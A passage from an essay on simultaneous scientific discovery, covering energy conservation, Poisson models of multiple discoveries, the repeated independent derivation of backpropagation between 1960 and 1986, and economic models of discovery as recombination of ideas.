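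Experimental discoveries raise the same difficulty. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, when many physicists were working with the same kind of electrical discharge tube. Ione recounts that two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away, and that William Crookes, who invented the tube, had noticed photographic plates fogging near it and blamed the manufacturer. One can count this as a multiple because several people had produced the effect, but only Röntgen investigated it and found that it came from a new kind of ray.

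Thomas Kuhn's 1959 paper *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* is the most detailed study of a simultaneously discovered theory. The principle is that energy can change form but cannot be created or destroyed. Between 1842 and 1847 four men announced versions of it: Robert Mayer, a German doctor; James Joule, a Manchester brewer's son; Ludwig Colding, a Danish engineer; and Hermann von Helmholtz, then an army surgeon. Kuhn added eight others who had stated part of it. Some had worked out how much mechanical work a given amount of heat could do, and others had argued that electricity, heat and motion were all forms of a single force.

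When he compared what the twelve had written, he found that hardly any two had said the same thing. He thought they had produced, quickly and in no particular order, the pieces from which other physicists soon put the theory together, rather than all discovering energy conservation. He gave three causes for the appearance of so many pieces within about twenty years. Experimenters had recently found many ways to convert one kind of effect into another, such as the battery and the electric motor. Engineers had drawn attention to how much work an engine delivers for its fuel. And German philosophy of nature had encouraged a belief in one force beneath all phenomena.

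Merton's defenders can answer that Mayer and Joule estimated the same quantity, even though their theories of heat differed. Mayer, a doctor, used published data on gases to calculate in 1842 that heating some water by one degree Celsius takes as much work as lifting the same weight of water about 365 metres. Joule's first figure, from an 1843 experiment with a hand-turned electromagnetic machine, was about 460 metres. The modern value is about 427. Kuhn's three causes also fit Merton's view, since they explain how the ingredients of the discovery came together.

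The historian Yehuda Elkana went further in 1970, questioning whether this was "a case of simultaneous discovery" at all. He argued that the four main figures had worked on different problems, and that nobody in 1847 had a clear concept of energy. Helmholtz used the German word *Kraft*, which covered what physicists now separate into force and energy. The concept became clear only in the 1850s, as William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), Rudolf Clausius and others worked on the consequences.

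If Elkana is right, there was no simultaneous discovery in the 1840s, because the discovery had not yet been made. A defender of Merton would point out that this still does not give the idea a single author. The work of the 1850s also includes a simultaneous discovery. Clausius in 1850 and Thomson in 1851 each put forward a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which concerns the direction in which heat flows, and Thomson wrote that he had reached his proof before he knew of Clausius's. Splitting a discovery into finer parts often replaces one coincidence with a smaller one, but an argument about paradigm-level ideas needs large coincidences.

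In *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), the economist Don Patinkin argued that two people have made the same discovery only if it is the central message of both their works, which a reader can judge from titles, summaries and what an author keeps repeating. His example was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Economists had claimed that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm reached the theory independently. Patinkin took Keynes's central message to be that changes in output bring saving and investment into balance, so an economy can settle at high unemployment. He held that Kalecki was mainly explaining investment cycles and that the Swedes were mainly explaining how prices move.

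Patinkin's test explains why Matthew's book on naval timber persuaded nobody of natural selection. But it is too strict as a test of whether an idea was within reach, because a person who states a principle in an appendix has still reached it. Patinkin's verdict on Kalecki also had opponents, including Joan Robinson, a member of Keynes's circle, who thought Kalecki had found the theory independently.

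In *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981), the sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued that a community makes something a discovery by treating it as one. His example was Gregor Mendel, who in the standard account found the laws of heredity in 1865 and went unnoticed until Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all found them again in 1900. Brannigan maintained that Mendel had been studying whether crossing plants could produce new species. Mendel became the founder of genetics in 1900 partly because Correns and de Vries were rivals, and Correns could deny de Vries credit for the law by giving it to Mendel.

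This may be a fair account of how Mendel got his reputation, but it doesn't explain his results with peas. Mendel had crossed plants that differed in one trait and found that about three-quarters of the grandchildren showed one form of it and a quarter the other. De Vries and Correns reported the same three-to-one ratio. Rivalry can't have caused plants to show that ratio, even though historians still dispute how much de Vries had worked out before he read Mendel, and several doubt that Tschermak understood the result.

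The critics' objection is weakest when the discovery is an object or a quantity. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, for example, both calculated where the same unseen planet, Neptune, should be. The objection is stronger for theories of structure. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel each proposed an arrangement of atoms around carbon that explained why some compounds come in two mirror-image forms. Van 't Hoff argued from the bonds of the carbon atom and Le Bel from symmetry, but chemists could draw many of the same predictions from either paper. The objection is strongest for whole frameworks, such as energy or natural selection, where the people concerned usually share a principle but differ over much of the rest. The lists mix all these kinds together, so a large total doesn't show how often people independently reach the same framework.

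### A thousand apples

Merton and Ogburn looked for a common cause of multiples, and so did others with different politics and philosophies. John Hedley Brooke, in the London Review of Books, notes that one philosopher took the carbon case to show that enough data make a theory an irresistible inference, while others could look to the economy, since the Britain of Darwin and Wallace was full of industrial competition. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance could explain the number of multiples. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach up and grab one of a thousand apples on a tree at random, some apples will have several hands on them and many will have none, although nothing about the apples or the people singles out any of them.

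The mathematics of this is the Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of people who find each discovery, the probability that exactly k people find a particular one is

P(k) = μᵏ e⁻ᵘ / k!

In the exponent, u stands for μ. The number e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so 3! is 6, and 0! is 1 by convention. With an average of one finder per possible discovery, P(0) is e⁻¹, or 0.368, so 37 per cent of possible discoveries go unfound. P(1) is also 0.368, P(2) is half of that, 0.184, and P(3) is a third of P(2), 0.061.

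Historians see only the 63.2 per cent of potential discoveries that somebody made. Of these, 58 per cent (0.368/0.632) are singletons, 29 per cent are doubles and 10 per cent are triples. A higher average would considerably lower the share of singletons.

| Average number of finders | Found by nobody | Found by one | Found by two | Found by three | Found by four or more | Multiples among those found |
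|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 36% | 14% | 4% | 1% | 35% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 6% | 2% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 27% | 18% | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 22% | 22% | 35% | 84% |

The formula works when many people each have a small chance of success. If a hundred people each have a one in a hundred chance, the probability that all of them miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, which is very close to the Poisson figure. If ten people each had a 90 per cent chance, nine would succeed on average, and nine or ten would succeed about three times in four. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used this kind of contrast to argue against the stronger claims about inevitability. If any competent person were bound to make a discovery once the time was ripe, the lists should be full of discoveries with many discoverers, but they consist mostly of pairs.

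Price compared the formula with Merton's tally, using an average of 1. For *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), Simonton assembled his own list of 579 multiples and found that an average of about 0.8 fitted it. The expected numbers below are scaled so that each column adds up to roughly the size of the list.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Formula, average 1 | Simonton's list | Formula, average 0.8 |
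|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 179 | 184 | 449 | 435 |
| Three | 51 | 61 | 104 | 116 |
| Four | 17 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Five | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Six or more | 11 | under 1 | 1 | under 1 |

For a model with a single adjustable number, this is a good fit to Simonton's list and to most of Merton's. It fails at the bottom of Merton's column, where there are 11 cases and the formula gives fewer than one. Estimating the average, μ, from neighbouring rows shows the failure more clearly. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so 51 triples and 179 doubles give an average of 0.85. The ratio of quadruples to triples is μ/4, which gives 1.33, and the ratio of quintuples to quadruples gives 1.76. The estimates rise, whereas with a single average they should be about the same apart from random variation.

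*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same kind of pattern on a larger scale. It compared the Poisson formula with a power law, in which frequency falls much more slowly as the number of discoverers rises. The data included Merton's 264 cases, a collection of 1,434 attributed to Simonton, and modern sets of papers and protein structures. Li, Lin and Wu concluded that the distribution has a long tail that the Poisson model does not capture.

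Chance can still produce a long tail if discoveries differ in how many people are pursuing them. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 0.2 finders and the other half an average of 1.8, which keeps the overall average at 1. Out of a thousand possible discoveries, about five would then have six or more finders, against 0.6 if all had the same average. This assumption also fits the modern evidence reviewed by Clancy, in which independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and less so for the rest. In the mixed case, 49 per cent of possible discoveries go unfound, compared with 37 per cent in the uniform one, because the extra searchers concentrate on discoveries that others are already likely to make.

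The true averages may be higher than the estimates, because Merton's forestalled multiples are missing from the lists: people who stopped work when they read the first paper were never recorded. They may also be lower, because a historian who judges sameness loosely can count two singletons as a double. The most serious problem is that the lists contain no singletons and no misses. The fit therefore rests entirely on discoveries made two or more times, and the claim that 37 per cent go unfound is an extrapolation to cases nobody has counted.

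### What chance implies about inevitability

If the average really is near 1, a discovery whose ingredients exist has about a 63 per cent chance of being made by somebody in the period concerned, so it is far from inevitable, but it is also far from dependent on one person. Among a thousand possible discoveries with a thousand finders, 368 finders are responsible for singletons and the other 632 share their discovery with someone. So although only 42 per cent of the discoveries made are multiples, 63 per cent of the discoverers share theirs. This second percentage is the redundancy of a discovery, the chance that someone else would have made it without its discoverer. With an average of 3, the redundancy is 95 per cent.

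If each generation's new searchers make a given discovery once on average, the chance that it is still unmade falls from 37 per cent after the first generation to 14 per cent after the second and 5 per cent after the third. Simonton can therefore be right about how likely a discovery was to come when it did, and Merton about whether it would come at all. Wallace had known Malthus's work and believed in evolution for ten years before he thought of natural selection, which fits a modest chance in any given year. But chance in this model covers everything about the search that nobody has measured, so the model does not explain why Wallace thought of Malthus during a fever in 1858 rather than in 1850.

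The same arithmetic bears on how many people should work on a problem, a question Merton raised in 1963 but could not answer. Governments were then worrying about "wasteful duplication" in research. Merton replied that duplication is wasteful for routine problems, which anyone who takes them up can solve, but that funding only one or two grants for a hard problem might mean that nobody solves it. There must be a best amount of redundancy, beyond which another searcher adds almost nothing. One can calculate it in the Poisson model. Raising the average from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a discovery to 63 per cent. Going from 1 to 2 adds 23 percentage points, and going from 2 to 3 adds fewer than 9. As the average rises from 1 to 3, the share of discoveries that are duplicated climbs from 42 to 84 per cent.

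Merton thought duplicate discoveries were useful. Two or three announcements are harder to overlook than one, which can get lost, as Mendel's did for 34 years. Duplicates also help confirm a result, though Merton noted that people sometimes make the same error independently.

Those shared errors matter because all the calculations assume that searchers fail independently. Lyell and Blyth, for example, both believed that species were fixed, and adding more naturalists with that belief would have helped little. If there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone in a field shares an assumption that hides the answer, adding searchers from that field cannot bring the chance that they all miss it below 50 per cent.

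## Backpropagation, 1960 to 1986

Nearly all of today's neural networks, including those behind language models, learn by backpropagation. The procedure rests on the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in November 1676, according to the web essay *The Backstory of Backpropagation*. Between about 1960 and 1986, at least half a dozen people or groups derived backpropagation, most of them for purposes unrelated to neural networks. Over the same years, the researchers who most wanted a way to train such networks failed to find one.

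Historians rarely know who tried to make a discovery and missed it, but several people who missed backpropagation gave interviews about it. Their accounts are recollections, though, often given decades later by people who cared about who got the credit.

### A network with one hidden unit

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and converts the sum into an output signal. To train the network, a programmer gives it examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is fairly easy for weights that lead directly to the output units, because the examples include the correct values for those units. But many networks have hidden units between the inputs and the outputs, and the examples don't include the correct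 values for those units.

Consider a network with two inputs, 1 and 2, one hidden unit and one output unit. The weights from the inputs to the hidden unit are 0.4 and −0.2, so the hidden unit's sum is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0. The hidden unit then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to its sum s. This function is a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.5 when s is 0. The output unit multiplies this by a third weight, 0.8, so the network's output is 0.4. If the right answer is 1 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is ½ × (1 − 0.4)² = 0.18.

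The backward pass finds how fast the error changes as each quantity changes, starting from the output.

1. For the output itself, the rate is the output minus the right answer, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.
2. The third weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so its rate is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3.
3. The hidden unit's output passes through the weight of 0.8, so its rate is −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48.
4. The sigmoid's slope is its output times one minus its output, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rate for the hidden unit's sum is therefore −0.48 × 0.25 = −0.12.
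5. The first two weights multiply inputs of 1 and 2, so their rates are −0.12 and −0.24.

Every multiplication here is an application of the chain rule: if a affects b and b affects c, the two rates multiply. A hidden unit connected to several output units receives a contribution from each, and adds them. In symbols, if δ is the rate for a unit's sum, h is the hidden unit's output, and w is the weight from the hidden unit to output unit k, then

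δ(hidden) = h(1 − h) × Σₖ δₖ wₖ.

The update subtracts a fraction of each rate from its weight. With a fraction of one half, 0.8 becomes 0.95, 0.4 becomes 0.46 and −0.2 becomes −0.08. The network's output is now 0.546, and its error has fallen from 0.18 to 0.103. Repeating such steps is called gradient descent, or hill-climbing when the aim is to raise a quantity.

A cruder way to get the same rates is to change one weight at a time and run the network again. Raising the first weight from 0.4 to 0.41 lowers the error by about 0.0012, which is 0.12 times the change. But this needs one run for each weight plus the original run, so four runs for this network. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1986 to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so each example would have needed 18,630 runs. One backward pass gets all the rates, because the hidden unit's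 −0.12 already accounts for everything between that unit and the error, and it can be reused for every weight leading into the unit.

Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes a 1982 remark by the optimisation specialist Phil Wolfe that, with care, calculating a function of n variables and all its partial derivatives usually takes 1.5 times as much work as calculating the function alone. Wolfe wrote that people commonly think the ratio is n + 1. Reverse mode needs extra memory because the backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward run in reverse order.

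### Aircraft, rounding errors and Freud

Aerospace engineers were the first to find the backward calculation, as far as anyone has shown. Kelley (1960) wanted the best path for an aircraft to fly. A flight unfolds moment by moment much as a signal passes through a network layer by layer, and the control settings at each moment correspond to the weights. The engineer starts with an imperfect path and solves a second set of equations, called adjoint equations, backwards from the end of the flight. Their solution gives the effect on the final result of a small change at any earlier moment, which is the role of −0.12 in the example. The engineer can then improve all the control settings at once and repeat. Kelley traced his main idea to a 1941 address by the mathematician Richard Courant, and called his own extension of it heuristic.

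Bryson (1962), working with Walter Denham, used adjoint equations to calculate the fastest climb and greatest altitude for a supersonic interceptor, and the longest range for an orbital glider. In the same year, Stuart Dreyfus derived the method using only the chain rule, without the more advanced mathematics of optimal paths. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus worked on the same kind of problem in the same field within about two years, so it is safer to count their work as one discovery than as three.

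Others found the method while working on less closely related problems. According to Griewank, Gerardi Ostrowski used the backward calculation around 1965 for models of chemical processes, and Gary Hachtel and colleagues used it in the 1960s to improve electronic circuits. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, needed it to study rounding errors. A computer keeps only so many digits, so every step of a long calculation introduces a small error. He wanted to know how much these errors together could distort the final result, which depends on how strongly each intermediate value affects it.

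An intermediate value can influence the result by several routes. Suppose a program calculates u₂ from its inputs, then u₃ from u₂, then u₄ from both u₂ and u₃. An error in u₂ reaches u₄ directly and also through u₃. Following every route separately typically takes an amount of work that grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. Linnainmaa instead worked backward from u₄, adding up the influences that arrived at each value, so he visited each step only once. He later recalled thinking of this in 1970, while sitting in the sun in a Copenhagen park.

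Linnainmaa described an efficient form of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish, and published some of the results in English in 1976. He did not present it as an efficient way to calculate rates of change, and Griewank found that it had drawn little response before he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Linnainmaa moved into artificial intelligence a few years after the 1976 paper and worked on simulating and optimising transport systems, but he apparently did not apply his method to neural networks before 1986.

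Around 1971, as a graduate student at Harvard, Paul Werbos wanted a mathematical model of intelligence. He later said he got the backward flow from Freud. In Freud's scheme, as Werbos describes it, if A causes B and B carries an emotional charge, energy flows back to A in proportion to the charge on B and the strength of the link between them. Step 3 of the example is the same calculation, with a charge of −0.6 and a strength of 0.8. Werbos had to supply step 4, the slope of the unit, from calculus.

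Werbos knew some of the engineers' work. He had studied decision and control for his master's degree, and his doctoral thesis, finished in 1974, cited related work in control theory. He said he could have derived his method from that work but found a direct proof easier. The thesis applied the method to forecasting nationalism and political assimilation and discussed neural networks only in passing. In a 1981 conference paper, published in 1982, he pointed out that the method would suit networks of units working in parallel.

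Three more derivations came in the 1980s, all from people who wanted to train hidden units. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, had set out to read everything he could find about neural networks, and he knew a rule for training a single layer of weights that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised around 1960. In 1982 he worked out how to extend it to several layers by first pretending that the units were linear, so that they passed on their sums unchanged, and then putting sigmoids back in. David Parker in the United States had a similar idea at about the same time, and Yann LeCun in France published a related one in 1985. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews, Olazaran judged that the three efforts were independent. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams announced a new learning procedure in *Learning representations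 by back-propagating errors* (1986), and this was the version that spread.

In the summer of 1987 Griewank, newly arrived at Argonne National Laboratory, independently rediscovered the backward calculation when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose derivatives could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself. A celebrated paper in *Nature* had described the method the year before, but it was not yet common knowledge among specialists in optimisation.

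Werbos doubted that Rumelhart's group had discovered backpropagation fully independently. He told Olazaran that he had once shown a flow chart of the method to Charles Smith at MIT while asking for money to develop it. Smith turned him down, moved to a foundation in California, and helped fund Rumelhart's group. Werbos accused nobody of plagiarism but believed that the idea had spread by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied it and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing. His account of reaching the method through the Widrow–Hoff rule supports him, as the Paris manuscripts support Leibniz, but it is weaker evidence because it is a recollection from 1995, whereas Leibniz wrote the manuscripts while he was developing calculus.

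### Who deserves the credit

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that the popular history credits the wrong people. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he traced the minimisation of errors in many-stage systems to the early 1960s and gradient descent to Jacques Hadamard in 1908. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, aimed at a review article by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, he assigns credit by date: Kelley and Bryson for the continuous form, Dreyfus for the derivation by the chain rule, Linnainmaa for the modern efficient version, with computer code, and Werbos for the first application to neural networks, in his 1982 paper. When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber objected to the wording of the award. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation" (Synced, *Who Invented Backpropagation?*,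 2020).

*The Backstory of Backpropagation* distinguishes priority from paternity, which means having intellectual descendants. It credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both, and so considers Werbos the best candidate for originator. This is generous to Werbos. His method did have users before 1986, since he built it into a statistics program at MIT, but if Rumelhart told the truth, the neural network researchers who adopted backpropagation in the late 1980s got it from Rumelhart's group.

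LeCun, one of the claimants, proposed dividing the credit differently in 1988. He thought one could credit the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin, among others, with the algorithm in the late 1950s, and that Rumelhart's group had added the interpretation: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm." Robert Hecht-Nielsen, another neural network researcher, traced the algorithm to a statistical method of 1951 and suspected that nobody had yet found the earliest version.

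The objection that supposed co-discoverers found different things is weaker here than it was for energy, because mathematicians can check whether two procedures are equivalent. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey by Baydin and colleagues, calls backpropagation essentially equivalent to the backward calculation that Linnainmaa and Griewank found. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990), Dreyfus showed that joining all the training examples into a single large network makes training a standard problem in control theory. In *On derivation of MLP backpropagation from the Kelley-Bryson optimal-control gradient formula* (2000), Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio derived backpropagation as a simplified version of the engineers' formula. Dreyfus was defending his own field's claim, but readers can check the derivations for themselves.

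The number of discoverers depends on what counts as the discovery. If it is the backward calculation, there were at least seven, working in fields whose researchers mostly did not read one another's work. If it is using that calculation to train hidden units, Werbos did so first, followed by Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart within a span of about three years. Either way, it was a multiple discovery. If it is that the method works well enough to be worth using, the discoverers were only Rumelhart, Hinton and the people around them.

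### Why it took so long

The most direct obstacle was the kind of unit researchers used. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled a nerve cell as something that either fires or does not, and most early networks used similar units, which gave 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. The graph of such a unit is flat everywhere except at the jump from 0 to 1. If the hidden unit in the example were of this kind, the slope in step 4 would be 0 instead of 0.25, the rate for its sum would be −0.48 × 0 = 0, and the first two weights would never change.

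Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known early networks, came close to backpropagation. His 1962 book has a section on units with smooth outputs, and a later chapter on what he called a "back-propagating error correction procedure" for hidden units, but he did not combine the two. The procedure used step units and rules of thumb for assigning errors to them, and he reported that it became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second.

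Widrow and Hoff had even more of the parts. They trained single units by gradient descent, and avoided the problem of the step function by measuring the error on the sum before it reached the threshold. When they added a second layer, they went back to rules of thumb. Widrow later recalled that they "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, and that nobody he knew was thinking about smooth units. *The Backstory of Backpropagation* considers whether his background misled him, since his doctoral thesis was on converting smooth signals into discrete ones, but rejects this as a full explanation because the other pioneers made the same mistake. It offers bad luck as a first guess.

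Bad luck seems too weak an explanation for a failure that nearly everyone in the field shared. Step units were a common assumption, like the belief in fixed species that kept Lyell and Blyth from discovering natural selection. The people who dropped the assumption came from outside the field, and included a psychologist and a student with a theory about Freud. Werbos said he had seen bursts of varying strength in a textbook's recordings of nerve cells, and this was his reason for using smooth units.

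A loss of interest in neural networks came later and explains less of the delay. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights could not do some simple tasks, and gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending the approach to more layers was sterile. Funding and attention moved elsewhere. That may well have lengthened the delay in the 1970s, but Rosenblatt and Widrow had already failed when the field was busy and well supported. Olazaran argues that the book also helped by making the training of hidden layers the field's outstanding problem. Rumelhart had read it and set out to solve that problem.

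Minsky told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, but Papert said that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. Papert was right about the small experiments. One trained a network with four hidden units to determine whether the number of 1s among four inputs was odd or even, which took 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 presentations. At roughly a hundred arithmetic operations per presentation, the training took under five million operations, which a large computer of the mid-1960s could have done in minutes.

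But small experiments were unconvincing. In 1988 Minsky and Papert looked at the same 45,200 presentations and wondered whether needing so many for so small a task was a good result or a bad one. They also expected gradient descent to get worse on larger problems, since a method that only goes downhill can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this rarely happened in their simulations. Settling the question required training large networks, and for that computing power did matter. Early training of NETtalk took roughly 12 hours of processor time on a 1980s machine.

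### Having it and seeing what it was for

Backpropagation seems to have been easy to find for people whose problem was already smooth, as an aircraft's motion is, and hard for people who had described their problem in ones and zeros. Several people found it, some of them easily. Minsky called the idea trivial, and Papert said that it was "in the culture". But Widrow, who wanted it badly and had been using gradient descent since about 1960, did not find it. Engineers had the method but were not working on neural networks, where researchers needed it.

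By 1970 both halves were in print in English, in engineering journals and in Rosenblatt's book. Anyone who had read and connected them could have had backpropagation for neural networks about 15 years early, which supports the case for discovery by a very well-read machine. But such a reader would also have had reason to drop the idea, because there was authoritative published support for the views that nerve cells are on or off, that hill-climbing fails on hard problems, and that more layers would not help.

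The alternative is that the step few people took was seeing what the method was good for. Werbos's experience at Harvard fits this well. Yu-Chi Ho, who was on his committee, had written a 1969 control theory textbook with Bryson that contains a very similar procedure. Werbos says Ho was sceptical that the method would work on networks. Stephen Grossberg, who built neural networks himself, told Werbos that it was either already known or wrong. When Werbos wrote out a simpler version, the committee agreed that it would work but said it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. In 1975 he gave a copy of his thesis, *Beyond Regression*, to the pattern recognition specialist Laveen Kanal, but it got buried on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether a title that mentioned training multilayer networks would have made a difference.

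The people who made backpropagation famous undervalued it at first. When Rumelhart described it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that hidden units that start out identical will receive the same corrections and stay identical, a problem that random starting weights solve. He then objected that the method would get stuck. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random, because he found its learning rule more beautiful. At a meeting in 1983, Rumelhart had slides ready on backpropagation and another method, and chose to present the other method. Sejnowski tried backpropagation that year and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine.

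Hinton returned to backpropagation only after more than a year of failing to make Boltzmann machines work well. He asked his students for a volunteer to program it, but they all refused, arguing that real nerve cells cannot send one another precise numbers. He wrote the program himself over a weekend. His first test had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and the network had to reproduce whichever input was on. He expected the hidden units to settle into the eight possible patterns of ones and zeros. When they did not, he concluded that the method was not much good, but then he saw that the error was zero.

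Yet Werbos had seen the use of backpropagation more than ten years earlier, with little effect. He had a method, a correct argument and a fair idea of the application, but no demonstration on a task that neural network researchers cared about. Rumelhart's group had demonstrations, and Minsky and Papert's challenge had prepared an audience for them. Seeing the use may have been rare, but so was the means of convincing others, and Werbos's proposal for work on networks went unfunded.

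## Models of discovery as recombination, 1998 to 2014

By 1970 both halves of backpropagation for neural networks had been published, yet over the next ten years apparently only Werbos combined them. How surprising that is depends on how many other combinations people could have tried, and on how they chose among them. Between 1998 and 2014 several researchers built mathematical or computer models of discovery as recombination. These models handle the number of combinations well but include much less about how people choose among them.

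### Pairs of ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his electric lamp before he found a filament that worked.

Each of n ideas can pair with n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950, and 1,000 give 499,500. The number of combinations grows much faster when they can include more than two ideas. Ten ideas form 1,013 sets of two or more, and according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on these models, 266 ideas form about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

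The stock grows because each success becomes an ingredient for further pairs. The essay's example starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs are any good. Rounding down each time, the process runs like this:

| Round | Ideas in stock | New pairs to test | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
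| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

If each test costs a million dollars, the sixth round costs about $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of US output in 2020. The seventh costs $153 trillion, more than seven times that output. From then on, the country could test only a shrinking fraction of the pairs.

Weitzman built this limit into his formula, which Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate. An economy with output Y spends a share s of it on research and divides the money equally among H new pairs, so each pair gets sY/H. The chance π that a pair yields a useful idea rises with the money spent on it. The number of useful new ideas is therefore

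H × π(sY/H).

Suppose a pair that gets x units of money has an x/(1 + x) chance of yielding a useful idea, and the whole budget is 100 units. Ten pairs get 10 units each and yield about 9 useful ideas. A hundred pairs get one unit each and yield 50. Ten thousand pairs yield 99, and a million yield just under 100. Once pairs are plentiful, adding more barely raises the number of useful ideas, which then depends on the budget. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies mostly in people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

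This makes it less safe to infer that a discovery will follow once its ingredients are available. In the seventh round of the example, a spending limit of $21 trillion would leave about six out of every seven good pairs untested, although all their ingredients exist. Weitzman had fixed research spending as a share of output. Tsur and Zemel let the economy choose it, and found that research may never be worth paying for in an economy that starts with too little capital, which then stagnates with its combinations untried.

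Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), a group that included Kauffman, drew a more confident conclusion from a related model. In their model, people combine or modify existing goods at random, and the group showed that a very long period of slow change leads, with probability one, to a sudden takeoff. They offered this as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Because the result sets no date for the takeoff, it is about as hard to refute as Merton's claim that every discovery would have come eventually.

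The fixed success rate is also doubtful. The economist Charles Jones asked what had become of the insight that combinations should be central to growth, and in 2021 he proposed a model in which ideas differ in quality. If the quality of each combination is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of new combinations beat a best existing idea that scores 0. About one in six beat a score of 1, and fewer than one in three million beat a score of 5. But the number of possible combinations also grows very rapidly, and in Jones's model the two effects cancel and give steady growth.

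They cancel only if people can sort the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* supports this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote of his own work that the useless combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor". But Poincaré could report only what he was conscious of, so he could not know what he had discarded without noticing. Hinton's first reaction to backpropagation shows that a very good researcher can reject the right combination even after a colleague explains it to him. In later models, AI systems do part of the sorting.

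### One step away

In Weitzman's formula any two ideas can form a pair. Kauffman's adjacent possible, which he set out at length in *Investigations* (2000), comes from chemistry, where most molecules do not react with most others. The adjacent possible of a vessel of molecules is every kind of molecule not yet in it that a single reaction among its contents could make. If the vessel holds hydrogen, oxygen and ethylene, water is one step away. Ethanol, which is made from ethylene and water, is two steps away, but it becomes adjacent once water forms. Each new molecule can therefore bring others within reach. Kauffman also argued that nobody can list in advance everything that might become possible for living things. If the same is true of ideas, the counts in the table above have no real equivalent, because nobody could state the total.

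In *Where Good Ideas Come From* (2010), the science and technology writer Steven Johnson used Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" to explain simultaneous discoveries, drawing on Ogburn and Thomas's list. One of his examples is oxygen. By the 1770s chemists had begun to think of air as a mixture of gases, and they had scales accurate enough to detect small changes in weight. Johnson argues that Scheele and Priestley could both isolate oxygen then because it had only just entered the adjacent possible.

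The adjacent possible explains why nobody isolated oxygen in 1600 better than it explains why Scheele and Priestley both did so within about three years of each other in the 1770s. Many other discoveries were also within reach then. If there were as many as Weitzman's arithmetic suggests, two people exploring them would usually find different things, so something must have steered both chemists towards oxygen.

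### Circuits from a single gate

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested how far small random steps could lead. They needed a domain where a program could tell whether a combination worked. Arthur points out in *The Nature of Technology* that a computer would have trouble judging whether a cross between papermaking and the Haber process, which makes ammonia, did anything useful. Logic circuits are easier to judge because a table of the outputs for every possible input describes exactly what a circuit does.

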